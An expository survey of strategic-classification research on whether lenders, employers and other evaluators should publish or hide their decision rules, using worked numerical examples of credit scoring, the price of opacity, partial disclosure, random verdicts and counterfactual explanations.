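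Paying down a credit card just before the reporting date can be gaming, improvement or the correction of an error. Card companies typically report each customer's balance to the credit bureaus once a month, and scoring models compare it with the card's limit. If a customer owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit and pays off $800 the day before the report, the reported balance is 10% of the limit instead of 90%.

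If the customer borrows the money back the next day, they have gamed the score. If they keep the balance low from then on, they have less debt and are probably a safer borrower. If they always pay the whole bill two weeks later anyway, they never carry debt from month to month, and the lower figure describes them more accurately. The lender can't tell from one report which kind of customer it has, but it could learn more from balances on several dates. Cofone and Strandburg's example of an employee who works hard just long enough to win a promotion raises the same problem. The customer could also cut the original figure from 90% to 45% without repaying anything, by opening a second card with the same limit.

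A student who hands in *fake homework*, using someone else's answers, gets marks without earning them. Teachers set homework partly to make students learn, so a student who would otherwise have done the work also learns less. Some students who look up the answers do work through them and learn something, though perhaps less than by solving the problems themselves. An hour spent this way might be mostly gaming with a little improvement.

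Responses like these are hard to fit into models that label each feature in advance as a cause or a mere correlate. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that evaluators often don't know enough to assign such labels. Its model allows for both manipulation and a chance of real improvement without them, and where manipulation occurs depends on the evaluator's rule.

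### When people are unsure what will help

The student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example knows both the grading rule and what an hour of each activity will achieve, but real applicants may know neither. Efthymiou and colleagues model someone who knows how far their score is below the threshold and looks for the easiest changes that give them a good enough chance of passing. This person may be unsure how much each feature counts, how strongly one feature affects another, or both.

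When people are unsure of only one of these, they tend to favour changes with a large expected effect and avoid those with an uncertain effect. Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points and wants to be sure of getting them. One unit of effort on paying off debt adds 5 or 15 points with equal probability, and the applicant won't find out which until the bank decides. One unit of effort on a cosmetic change adds exactly 8. Paying off debt adds more on average, but the applicant would need two units of it to be certain of passing and only 1.25 units of the cosmetic change. If the bank revealed that paying off debt adds 10 points per unit, one unit would be enough, and the applicant would choose to pay off debt.

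When people are unsure of both the rule and the causes, finding the best response is a much harder mathematical problem. Efthymiou and colleagues show that it is "non-convex", so standard optimisation methods may not find the best answer. Ordinary applicants probably wouldn't find it either. Telling people the rule removes only part of this difficulty, because they may also need to know which actions will change the features it uses.

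Efthymiou and colleagues also ran a simulation based on a study of heart disease. It included four habits (drinking, diet, exercise and smoking) and four conditions (diabetes, high blood fats, high blood pressure and obesity). The simulated doctor's rule counted only the conditions, which are easier to measure. Patients knew how habits affect the conditions but were unsure how much each condition counted. They still put substantial effort into improving their habits, because a better diet improves several conditions at once, much as studying raises both marks in the classroom example.

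As the patients became less sure of the rule, they put a smaller share of their effort into habits. The payoff from a better diet depends on the unknown weights of several conditions, so treating a condition directly became the safer choice. This suggests that secrecy can discourage the changes an evaluator most wants, although the result comes from simulated patients who knew the causes perfectly. The theory also allows for the opposite effect, because people who are unsure only about the payoff from undesirable changes will put less effort into those changes.

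Whether people manipulate or improve also depends on how far they are from the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models manipulation as easy but liable to fail, and improvement as harder but certain to work. People just below the threshold manipulate, while some of those further below improve if improvement is easy enough. Moving the threshold changes who falls into each group, but the pattern depends on how difficult and effective the two options are. An announced threshold could therefore lead one applicant to pad their record and another, with a lower score, to pay off debts.

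Advice can also go out of date when people follow it. A bank might tell refused applicants which changes would get them approved, then update its model after many of them have made those changes. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proves that the advice can stop being valid even if the bank recommends only changes to causes of the target quality. This can happen when the bank's model also uses effects of that quality, because those effects influence what people do, which changes what the bank can infer from their new records. The only remedy then is a model that doesn't rely on those effects.

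### Who decides what counts as gaming

The evaluator usually decides what quality to look for, and so strongly influences which responses count as gaming. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word often carries a moral judgment from the point of view of whoever runs the system. A credit card company that cares about profit might earn more from customers who pay late fees. A customer who sets up automatic payments after learning how the company scores people becomes more reliable but less profitable. This response is improvement if the target quality is reliability, but not if it is profitability.

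One reply is that once an evaluator has named the quality it is looking for, it doesn't get to decide whether an action raises that quality. That is a causal question that outsiders can investigate. A bank that says it wants to know who will repay can't turn punctual payment into gaming by disapproving of it. Efthymiou and colleagues distinguish changes that work from changes the evaluator prefers. Drugs that lower cholesterol can reduce the risk of heart disease, so a patient who takes them has improved their health, even though a doctor might prefer that they eat better.

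This reply doesn't help if the evaluator has chosen a bad target or a harmful rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool counts past use of public services such as food aid, so families may try to look less risky by avoiding help they need. Calling this gaming would blame the families for a problem with the rule. Cofone and Strandburg judge responses by their effect on society, so they can approve of a response that defeats a biased hiring program. But people disagree about what is good for society, so their approach makes the moral dispute explicit without settling it.

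Miller and colleagues cite Jenna Burrell and co-authors, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over the rules used to judge them, whether or not it improves anything. That seems right for an applicant who changes their name to escape racial bias, but much less so for someone who fakes a medical qualification. An evaluator who wants to keep a rule secret because people would game it should therefore at least say what quality the rule is meant to measure. Otherwise, nobody else can check whether the responses the evaluator fears are gaming.

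## Open and hidden classifiers compared

Researchers in strategic classification have used mathematical models to study whether an evaluator makes fewer mistakes by publishing its decision rule or by hiding it. Most of the models below treat every strategic response as gaming. They leave out any real improvement that disclosure brings about, so when disclosure does better in these models, it is only because the evaluator's decisions are more accurate.

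### The standard model

Much of this work builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find this out can fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game with two moves. The evaluator goes first and commits to a rule *f*, which gives each set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each person then sees the rule and may change their features from *x* to *u* at a cost *c*(*x*, *u*). They choose the *u* that maximises

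*f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. People who would fail therefore move to the lowest-cost features that pass, if the move costs less than 2. People who would pass anyway stay where they are. The evaluator's error is the share of people who get the wrong verdict after everyone has moved. The right verdict depends on a person's original features, so in this model buying books never makes a child a better pupil.

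An example shows why it matters that the evaluator can plan ahead. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score, and the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applicants who start at 0 or above will repay and the rest won't. Each applicant can raise their score by at most 2. If the bank publishes a threshold of 0, everyone between −2 and 0 will move up to it, and the bank will wrongly accept about 48% of all applicants. If it publishes a threshold of 2, only those who started at 0 or above can reach it. The bank then makes no errors, so 2 is the strategy-robust threshold.

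This accuracy requires creditworthy applicants whose scores start between 0 and 2 to raise them to get a loan they already deserved. Averaged over all creditworthy applicants, this reduces their gain by about 1.2, out of a possible 2.

Real evaluators consider many features, which makes robust rules harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method with close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a move is an amount set by the new features minus an amount set by the old ones, or zero if the result is negative. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this seems unrealistic, because between any two sets of features, a move in at least one direction must then be free. An applicant with a long credit history and heavy debts could switch to a short history and light debts at no cost, or the other way round. For costs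 in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding a roughly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing a message. A spammer who removes a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. The robust rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and these estimates were quite inaccurate.

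Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak. They hoped a robust public rule would sometimes do as well as a secret one, but allowed that in other cases the analysis might show that secrecy was necessary.

### The price of opacity

For extra protection, a cautious bank might keep a robust rule secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls such a firm "optimistic" because it assumes that people who have to guess the rule will behave almost as if they knew it.

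To measure the damage if this is wrong, let *g* be the rule people think the evaluator is using, and let err(*f*, *g*) be the evaluator's error when it uses *f* and people respond to *g*. Then

price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The price of opacity is the error when people respond to their guess of the rule, minus the error when they respond to the true rule. The evaluator uses the same rule in both cases. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that this price can be positive.

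In the bank example, the threshold is 2 and the error is zero if everyone knows it. If the bank hides it and everyone guesses 1.8, applicants between −0.2 and 1.8 move up to 1.8 and stop. Those between 1.8 and 2 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, although those who started between 0 and 2 would have repaid. They make up about 48% of all applicants and 95% of the creditworthy ones.

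If everyone guesses 2.2 instead, applicants above 0.2 move up to 2.2 and pass, though they move slightly further than they need to. Those between 0 and 0.2 think they can't reach the threshold and give up, so the bank wrongly rejects about 8% of applicants.

| Everyone's guess | Creditworthy applicants the bank rejects | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Those between 0 and 2 | 48 points |
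| 1.99 | Those between 0 and 2 | 48 points |
| 2 (correct) | None | 0 |
| 2.01 | Those between 0 and 0.01 | 0.4 points |
| 2.2 | Those between 0 and 0.2 | 8 points |

A small mistake about where a threshold lies can change the verdict for a large part of the population, because people who respond to a threshold gather at it. Ghalme and colleagues call this part the *enlargement set*, which contains everyone who would get one verdict by responding to the true rule and another by responding to the guess. A guess of 1.8 is wrong only about scores between 1.8 and 2, where 1.3% of applicants start, but if everyone guesses 1.8, the enlargement set consists of everyone who starts between 0 and 2.

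Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set would pass if they knew the rule and fails if they have to guess it. Hiding the rule therefore adds an error for each qualified person in the set and removes one for each unqualified person. The "price of opacity" is the share of the population that is in the set and qualified, minus the share that is in the set and unqualified.

This leads to a sufficient condition for a positive price:

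share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2*ε*

Here *f*\* is the best rule available to the evaluator when people know the rule, and *ε* is the extra error of the rule the evaluator uses, learned from limited data. The error of *f*\* plus *ε* is the error of the published rule, so the condition requires the enlargement set to contain more than twice as many people as the published rule would misjudge.

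The published rule would wrongly accept every unqualified person in the set, so there can't be more of these people than that rule has errors. Suppose the published rule would misjudge 5% of people and the enlargement set contains 15%. Then at most 5% of the population is in the set and unqualified, at least 10% is in it and qualified, and the price of opacity is at least the difference, 5 points. An evaluator would find the condition hard to check, though, because the size of the set depends on what people guess.

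The extreme figures in the table also depend on people stopping exactly at the threshold they guessed. Someone who knows they are guessing might aim higher to be safe. If everyone guesses 1.8 but aims for 2.1, the bank wrongly rejects only those between 0 and 0.1, or 4% of applicants. Ghalme and colleagues suggest more realistic models of how people handle their uncertainty as a topic for future work.

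### Simulated applicants and real loan data

Ghalme and colleagues simulated the bank example with 5,000 applicants, using most of them to train the bank's rule and the rest to test it. Each test applicant guessed the threshold from the scores and verdicts of a random sample of other people. The price of opacity was about 50 points when applicants saw only a few cases. It fell to about 30 points at around 100 cases and then stopped falling, even though the guesses were by then very accurate. This may be because even small errors matter, since the table shows that the price is still about 24 points if half of the applicants guess even slightly too low and the other half slightly too high. The price also remained large in further simulations with many features instead of one.

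They then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They judged each request on six features that borrowers can change: available credit, loan size, share of accounts in good standing, share of card limits used, number of credit inquiries and length of credit history. A simple linear rule was 84% accurate when no applicants changed their features. The robust rule of Hardt and colleagues came close to that accuracy when applicants knew the rule and changed their features in response.

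The robust rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate when applicants had to guess it from a few cases. The gap was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 cases, far more than an ordinary borrower could collect. With 1,024 cases, most applicants changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped short of the threshold, like the applicants who guess 1.8 in the example.

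Creditworthy applicants bore much of the harm. When people saw few cases, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have got a loan under the open rule were refused one under the hidden rule. Those with fewer sources of information did worse. Ghalme and colleagues illustrated this with Prosper's real social network, assuming that users could see the features and verdicts of their friends and friends of friends. One user would have passed without changing her features, but she changed them because nearly all of her contacts had been refused, and the change led to her refusal. Another could have passed by making a worthwhile change, but she had few contacts, wrongly concluded that the change needed was too great, and didn't try.

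These results are weaker evidence about lending than the size of the dataset suggests. The study counts applicants as "creditworthy" if Prosper had given them a credit grade of B or better, and doesn't check whether they repaid. It also simulates how applicants respond, whereas a field experiment in Kenya measured what real people did when they learned a scoring rule.

### What if the bank hides a different rule?

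The price of opacity compares disclosing a robust rule with hiding the same rule. But a bank that could keep its rule secret would have no reason to use a robust one. If applicants couldn't respond at all, the bank could use a threshold of 0 and make no errors, and nobody would have to spend anything to get a loan. With the same applicants, a threshold of 2 would wrongly reject the many qualified people who score between 0 and 2.

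| | Error with a threshold of 0 | Error with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants know the rule and respond | 48% | 0 |
| Applicants can't respond | 0 | 48% |

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, cite a general result that the best accuracy an evaluator can achieve is the same whether people respond to a known rule or don't respond at all. Full disclosure and perfect secrecy can therefore be equally accurate if the evaluator picks the right rule for each, and in the bank example perfect secrecy burdens applicants less. Ghalme and colleagues have shown that hiding a rule built for people who can see it can be a bad mistake, but this doesn't establish that open rules are more accurate than hidden ones.

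Perfect secrecy is rare. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. People usually have some belief about a hidden rule and act on it.

If the bank knew what applicants believed, it could design its rule around that belief. Ghalme and colleagues prove that an evaluator with this knowledge can learn a nearly optimal rule from enough data. How good that rule is depends on the belief. Suppose everyone believes the threshold is 2.2, whatever the bank does. Creditworthy applicants above 0.2 move up to 2.2, and everyone below 0.2 stays put. The bank can then secretly use a threshold of 0 and make no errors. But if everyone believes the threshold is 1.8, the applicants between −0.2 and 0 also move up to 1.8, where the bank can't distinguish them from the creditworthy ones. Its best option is to accept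 them all, with an error of 8%.

Such beliefs probably wouldn't last. If the bank lent to people with scores of 0.1 while everyone believed the threshold was 2.2, people would find out, and those with negative scores would start to raise them.

The price of opacity can also be negative, even for a rule that the evaluator meant to be robust. Suppose the bank misjudges how far applicants can move up and sets its threshold at 1.5. If it publishes the threshold, everyone above −0.5 can reach it, and the bank wrongly accepts 19% of applicants. If it hides the threshold and everyone guesses 2, only the creditworthy applicants move up far enough, and the bank makes no errors. The price of opacity is then −19 points, because the applicants' wrong guess cancels out the bank's mistake. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population drawn from a mixture of two bell curves and found that the price stayed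 negative no matter how many cases people saw.

Hikri and Rosenfeld argue that an evaluator can sometimes do best by disclosing only a range of possible rules, rather than everything or nothing.

### When people learn from past rules

People often base their beliefs about a hidden rule on its earlier versions. University applicants, for example, can look up last year's cut-off. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models an evaluator that judges people one at a time, learns from its mistakes and may change its rule after each person. If the evaluator hides its current rule, people respond to a weighted average of its past rules.

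The weights depend on a number *γ* between 0 and 1. The latest rule has a weight of 1, the one before it *γ*, the one before that *γ*², and so on. If *γ* is close to 0, people consider only the latest rule. If it is close to 1, they give nearly equal weight to every rule the evaluator has ever used. Roughly 1/(1 − *γ*) past rules matter to them, or about ten when *γ* = 0.9.

Three other quantities matter:

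- *k*<sub>in</sub> is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same features. If ten kinds of applicant can all produce the same CV, it is at least ten.
- *k*<sub>out</sub> is the largest number of options that any one person has.
- *d* measures how complex the set of candidate rules is. It equals the number of mistakes that the best learning method might have to make if nobody responded strategically.

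The table gives the number of mistakes in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Situation | Mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes each rule | *k*<sub>out</sub> × *d* |
| It hides the current rule: the most it needs to make | *k*<sub>in</sub> × *k*<sub>out</sub> × *d* / (1 − *γ*), or the number of candidate rules if that is smaller |
| It hides the current rule and people go by the last one: unavoidable in some cases | *k*<sub>in</sub> × *k*<sub>out</sub> × *d* |
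| It hides the current rule, for any *γ*: unavoidable in some cases | *d* / (1 − *γ*), or the number of candidate rules if that is smaller |

Hiding the rule can therefore multiply the evaluator's mistakes by *k*<sub>in</sub> or by 1/(1 − *γ*). Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is sometimes unavoidable, but they use a different example for each, so they don't show that an evaluator must ever face both in full.

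The factor *k*<sub>in</sub> appears because hiding the rule also hides information from the evaluator. Suppose three kinds of applicant can all make their files look the same, but only one kind is creditworthy. The evaluator doesn't yet know which kind that is and starts by rejecting everyone. If the rule is public, a creditworthy applicant can see that no change will help and leaves their file alone. When the evaluator finds out that the rejection was a mistake, it also learns which kind is creditworthy. If the rule is hidden, the applicant may alter their file in the hope of passing, and the evaluator learns only that it rejected a creditworthy applicant.

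The factor 1/(1 − *γ*) appears because people keep responding to old rules. Suppose the evaluator finds the perfect rule after using a bad one for a long time. The new rule outweighs the old one in people's minds only after seven rounds if *γ* is 0.9, and only after 69 rounds if *γ* is 0.99. Until then people still aim for the old rule, so the evaluator can keep misjudging them even with the perfect rule.

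This makes frequent changes harmful for an evaluator that hides its rule. Shao and colleagues limit the damage by keeping each rule until it has made a certain number of mistakes, which is 12 when *γ* is 0.9. Uber closed some loopholes by frequently changing its hidden system, but the changes may also have left drivers with outdated ideas of what the company wanted.

These are worst-case bounds, and an ordinary sequence of applicants may cause far fewer mistakes. The proofs assume that some candidate rule would make no mistakes and that the evaluator doesn't choose its rules at random. They also assume that people know every past rule exactly and that the evaluator eventually learns the truth about everyone it judges, but a bank usually can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

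### Revealing a random choice of rule

An evaluator could also draw its rule at random for each person and, before that person responds, reveal either the drawn rule or only the probabilities. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares the two options by the evaluator's *regret*, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule.

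If people know only the probabilities, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of people judged. One of the paper's examples has ten candidate rules, each accepting a different one of ten credentials. Whatever probabilities the evaluator announces, an adversary who chooses the next applicant can find one whom the evaluator will misjudge at least half the time, but no more than one of the ten rules would misjudge that applicant. Over 1,000 applicants, the evaluator can expect at least 500 mistakes. The ten rules together would make at most 1,000, so the best of them would make at most 100.

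An evaluator that reveals the draw before people respond can do much better. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a method whose regret grows in proportion to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *T* is the number of people judged, provided the adversary has fixed the order of applicants in advance. When the number of people rises a thousandfold, total regret rises only a hundredfold, so regret per person falls by 90%.

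In this method, the evaluator occasionally announces in advance that it will accept everyone. People who know they will pass have no reason to change their features, so the evaluator sees their unaltered features and can work out how each candidate rule would have classified them. Without the announcement, people would still change their features and the evaluator would learn much less.

In this method, the evaluator keeps one secret from the adversary, who must choose the next applicant before the draw and so can't pick someone to suit the rule. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the evaluator's interests are opposed to the adversary's but partly shared with the applicants. For example, the evaluator and a qualified applicant both want the applicant to pass.

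This is compatible with the case for hiding exam questions or the position of a police patrol. In Lazear's model, students who do not know the questions learn more topics, and drivers who do not know where the police are obey the speed limit on more of the road, which is what the examiner and the police want. In the model of Ahmadi and colleagues, nothing applicants do makes them more qualified, so uncertainty cannot lead to useful effort.

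### When the firm gains and applicants lose

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* makes an assumption more favorable to secrecy than the work on guessing does. It assumes that nobody can game a hidden feature, because there are too many possible features for guessing to be worthwhile. The paper still finds that disclosure can benefit the firm, and its model, unlike the others here, allows some responses to make people more productive.

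This example uses invented numbers that fit the model. A firm has 100 applicants, 50 of them talented, and pays each worker 10. A talented worker produces 15 and an untalented one produces nothing, but education adds 4 to either one's output. The firm can see who has an education but not who is talented. It has noticed that 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others wear glasses, which don't affect the work. Once applicants know that glasses count, anyone can wear a pair at practically no cost. Education costs a talented applicant 5 and an untalented one 12.

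If the firm hides its rule, it hires the 50 applicants with glasses, 40 of whom are talented. They produce 600 and the firm pays them 500, so it gains 100. Nobody gets an education. Talented applicants know that the firm uses some feature that favours them, so they have an 80% chance of a job paying 10. That is worth 8 on average, while paying for an education would guarantee the job but leave them with only 5. Applicants as a group gain 500.

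If the firm publishes its rule, everyone wears glasses and the firm learns nothing from the glasses. Talented applicants then need an education to stand out, and the others don't copy them because an education would cost them more than the job pays. The firm hires the 50 talented applicants, who produce 19 each, so disclosure raises its gain from 100 to 450. The applicants earn 500 but spend 250 on education, so disclosure cuts their gain from 500 to 250.

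The result reverses if education is cheap, costing a talented applicant 1 and an untalented one 1.5. Everyone gets an education whether or not the rule is public. With a hidden rule, the firm can still use glasses to tell applicants apart, so it hires 50 people and gains 300. With a public rule, it can't tell them apart, but the average applicant now produces 11.5, so it hires all 100 and gains 150. Making the rule public raises the applicants' gain from 375 to 875.

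| Cost of education (talented, others) | Firm's gain: hidden rule | Firm's gain: public rule | Applicants' gain: hidden rule | Applicants' gain: public rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 12 | 100 | 450 | 500 | 250 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 300 | 150 | 375 | 875 |

The paper finds that this conflict is typical. When the firm prefers a public rule, applicants as a group usually prefer a hidden one, and vice versa. It also finds that both gain when education is moderately expensive and adds enough to productivity.

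A hidden feature that predicts talent well can strengthen the firm's reasons to reveal it. The more accurately glasses predict talent, the less reason talented applicants have to get an education while the rule is secret. A manager who looks only at the current model's accuracy would conclude that such a feature has to stay secret, and would overlook that secrecy discourages applicants from becoming more productive. The published version of *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* therefore advises firms to use transparency to motivate people to invest in more desirable features.

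That advice serves the firm, but disclosure may not leave applicants better off. In the first example, the talented applicants have to pay for an education to get jobs that most of them would have got anyway. Applicants might still be entitled to know the rule, even if disclosure doesn't make them better off.

### Assumptions and verdicts

These results are compatible, because the models make different assumptions about what people do when they can't see the rule and about what else the evaluator could do.

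| Source | What people do if the rule is hidden | Other important assumptions | Verdict on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Not modelled | Every response is gaming; the evaluator knows what changes cost | A public rule can come close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable |
| Ghalme and colleagues | Respond to a rule they have guessed from other people's verdicts | The evaluator uses the same robust rule whether or not it publishes it | Publishing is more accurate if guessing changes enough verdicts, but hiding is sometimes better |
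| Hikri and Rosenfeld | Change their features only if they would pass under every rule the evaluator might be using | The evaluator chooses how much uncertainty to create, within limits set by a regulator | Full disclosure isn't always best |
| Shao and colleagues | Respond to an average of past rules | A perfect rule exists; applicants arrive in the worst possible order | Hiding the current rule can multiply mistakes |
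| Ahmadi and colleagues | Respond to the probabilities of different rules | An adversary chooses the applicants; every response is gaming | The evaluator should reveal its random choice before people respond |
| *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* | Can't game the hidden feature, but can get an education | Education makes people more productive | The firm gains in some cases and loses in others, usually at odds with applicants |

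## Disclosing part of the rule

Most evaluators disclose only part of their rule. A technology company might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. Researchers have modelled partial disclosure in several ways, and Podimata notes that none has become standard.

### Ruling out some possibilities

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, people start with shared beliefs about which rule the evaluator might be using. The evaluator truthfully rules out some of the possibilities, and people update their beliefs. They then choose the change that best balances their chance of passing against the cost of making it.

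Disclosing part of the rule can work better than publishing all of it or saying nothing, as one of the paper's examples shows (its numbers are multiplied by 100 here). A bank wants to approve people who score at least 30. It has an unqualified applicant who scores 0 and a qualified one who scores 40. Each applicant gains 100 by passing and loses 1 for every point they add to their score. The cut-off is 50, but the applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50, and a 70% chance that it is 70.

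If the bank publishes the cut-off, both applicants raise their scores to 50 and pass. If it says nothing, both raise their scores to 70 to be safe and pass. Now suppose the bank announces only that the cut-off isn't 70. The applicants then think there is a two-thirds chance that it is 10 and a one-third chance that it is 50.

| Applicant | Expected gain from aiming to pass only if the cut-off is 10 | Expected gain from going up to 50 | Result |
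|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (starts at 0) | 67 − 10 = 57 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Stops at 10 and fails |
| Qualified (starts at 40) | 67 − 0 = 67 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Goes up to 50 and passes |

Either applicant gains 33 by making certain of a pass, but the qualified applicant must give up 10 to do so and the unqualified one 40, so only the qualified one does it.

The bank has to choose its announcement carefully. If it had ruled out 10 instead of 70, both applicants would have gone up to 70 and passed. Publishing a cut-off of 110 would also have separated them, because the unqualified applicant wouldn't find it worthwhile to go that high, but the qualified applicant would then have had to spend 70 instead of 10.

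The announcement is true, but it works by encouraging the unqualified applicant to aim for a cut-off that the bank doesn't use. If applicants compared results afterwards, they would learn that 10 is too low, and the same announcement probably wouldn't work again.

A bank can also announce a range, which may make up for a badly chosen cut-off. In the earlier example, applicants who started at 0 or above would repay, and nobody could gain by raising their score more than 2. Publishing a cut-off of 1.5 let in many who wouldn't repay. Suppose the bank instead says the cut-off is between 1.5 and 2, and applicants think every value in that range equally likely. Their best choice is to aim for 2, which is worthwhile only for those who started above 0, so the bank makes no errors. But if it announced a range from 0 to 3, nobody would try to raise their score. Passing is worth two units of effort,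 and each unit would add 1 to a score, raising the chance of passing by at most a third. The bank would then wrongly reject the 43% of applicants who start between 0 and 1.5.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* proves that finding the best announcement is "NP-hard" when people's beliefs can take any form, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The evaluator may need to leave in several false possibilities whose probabilities add up to an exact total, and picking numbers from a long list to reach an exact total is known to be hard. Finding the best announcement becomes easy if people think every candidate cut-off is equally likely. People can face a hard problem too, because the steps needed to work out the best response to many possible rules can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Real applicants would presumably use some shortcut, and the evaluator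 would have to guess which one.

How much to disclose also depends on which errors matter most. The paper proves that when a cut-off is at least as strict as the true standard, publishing it keeps wrongful rejections as low as any partial release could. Disclosing nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full publication, though a partial release sometimes does better than both, as in the example. An agency that wants every eligible family to receive a benefit therefore has a stronger reason to publish its cut-off than a lender whose main worry is bad loans.

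### Leaving the weights uncertain

*U.S. News* has ranked American law schools by a published formula. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise their median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The paper examines whether uncertainty about the formula's weights could discourage this.

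In one model, an employer wants each worker to do two tasks. Every worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task earns more, and workers learn the result only after they have done the work.

Suppose a worker has ten hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on the easier task and 1 unit an hour on the other (the numbers are invented). If the employer pays 1 per unit for either task, the worker spends all ten hours on the easier one and earns 11. Now suppose the employer pays 2 per unit for the task the coin selects and nothing for the other.

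| Hours on the easier task | Pay if that task counts | Pay if the other task counts | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |

A worker who dislikes risk will give up 0.5 on average to avoid a 50% chance of earning nothing, so they will do both tasks.

An employer who knew which task each worker found harder could pay more for that task. If an employer without this knowledge let workers choose between two pay schemes, they would tend to choose the one that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of open schemes with fixed rates per unit can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

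Workers want higher pay in return for the risk that uncertain weights create. An open scheme is better if the employer knows which task each worker prefers, or doesn't care much about balance. It is also better if workers hardly mind risk, since they would then choose the gamble between 22 and 0 for its higher average. Uncertainty works best when workers have only a slight preference between the tasks, or when they strongly dislike risk and the employer can measure their performance accurately.

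The argument also depends on paying a fixed rate per unit. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that an open scheme with a more complex formula could produce the same effort for less money, but they think workers would struggle to understand it. But some of these formulas are simple. If the employer in the example openly paid 2 for each unit of whichever task the worker did less of, the worker would divide the time almost equally and earn about 10.5. An employer should probably try something like this before using a coin toss.

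However, the safer option isn't always the one the evaluator wants. For these workers, it is to balance their tasks, but for the simulated heart patients described earlier, it was to treat a condition directly instead of improving their habits.

### Random verdicts

An evaluator that makes its verdict partly random can publish its full rule and still leave people unsure whether they will pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are qualified and score 2, the highest possible score. The others score 1 and can raise this to 2, but doing so uses up half of what passing is worth to them. Under any rule without randomness, either everyone passes or everyone fails, so the evaluator judges half the applicants correctly.

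Suppose the evaluator instead announces that it will accept everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 now increases the chance of passing from 50% to 100%. This benefit exactly equals the effort required, so nobody gains by raising their score. The evaluator correctly judges all the qualified applicants and half of the others, so it is right 75% of the time.

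The evaluator has an incentive to break its promise. Once everyone has kept their original score, it can see exactly who is qualified, and it would make no errors if it rejected everyone who scored 1. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, this incentive exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. If applicants expect the evaluator to break its promise, they will raise their scores. The evaluator therefore needs a way to commit to the random rule, such as letting an auditor supervise the draw.

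Even a trustworthy evaluator may be unable to use a random rule, because the law may require it to treat identical applicants identically. Competition causes difficulties too. If two banks each randomly accept half of those who score 1, an applicant with that score who applies to both has a 75% chance of getting at least one loan.

The alternative is to make the information noisy. Suppose the bank sees only a report that always shows 2 for qualified applicants and shows 1 or 2 with equal probability for the rest. It can then follow a fixed rule of accepting everyone whose report shows 2, and again be right 75% of the time. It isn't tempted to change the rule because it never sees the accurate scores. Braverman and Garg suggest that policymakers could achieve something like this by restricting the information evaluators may use.

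In both versions, half of the unqualified applicants pass by chance. Even if the other half know the whole rule, only chance explains why they failed and someone just like them passed.

### Explaining individual results

Evaluators can also explain one person's result without publishing the rule. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have altered the verdict, such as "you would have been approved if your debt had taken 56% of your income". An *action recommendation*, which is a broader category, suggests a change and states the resulting score or verdict. Other explanations describe how the rule treats cases similar to the person's own, for example by stating how many points each feature adds.

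A description of how the rule works near one case can be accurate and still mislead. Under the invented loan rule, suppose an applicant has 58 months of on-time payments, an oldest account of more than five years, and debt that takes 65% of their income. They get 116 + 60 − 65 = 111 points, nine short of the required 120. If the bank tells them that each month of on-time payments adds two points, they may put off buying a car and make five more payments. But the program counts only 60 months, so their score would rise to 115 and the bank would refuse them again. The counterfactual about debt would not have misled them, because with debt at 56% of their income they would have had exactly 120 points.

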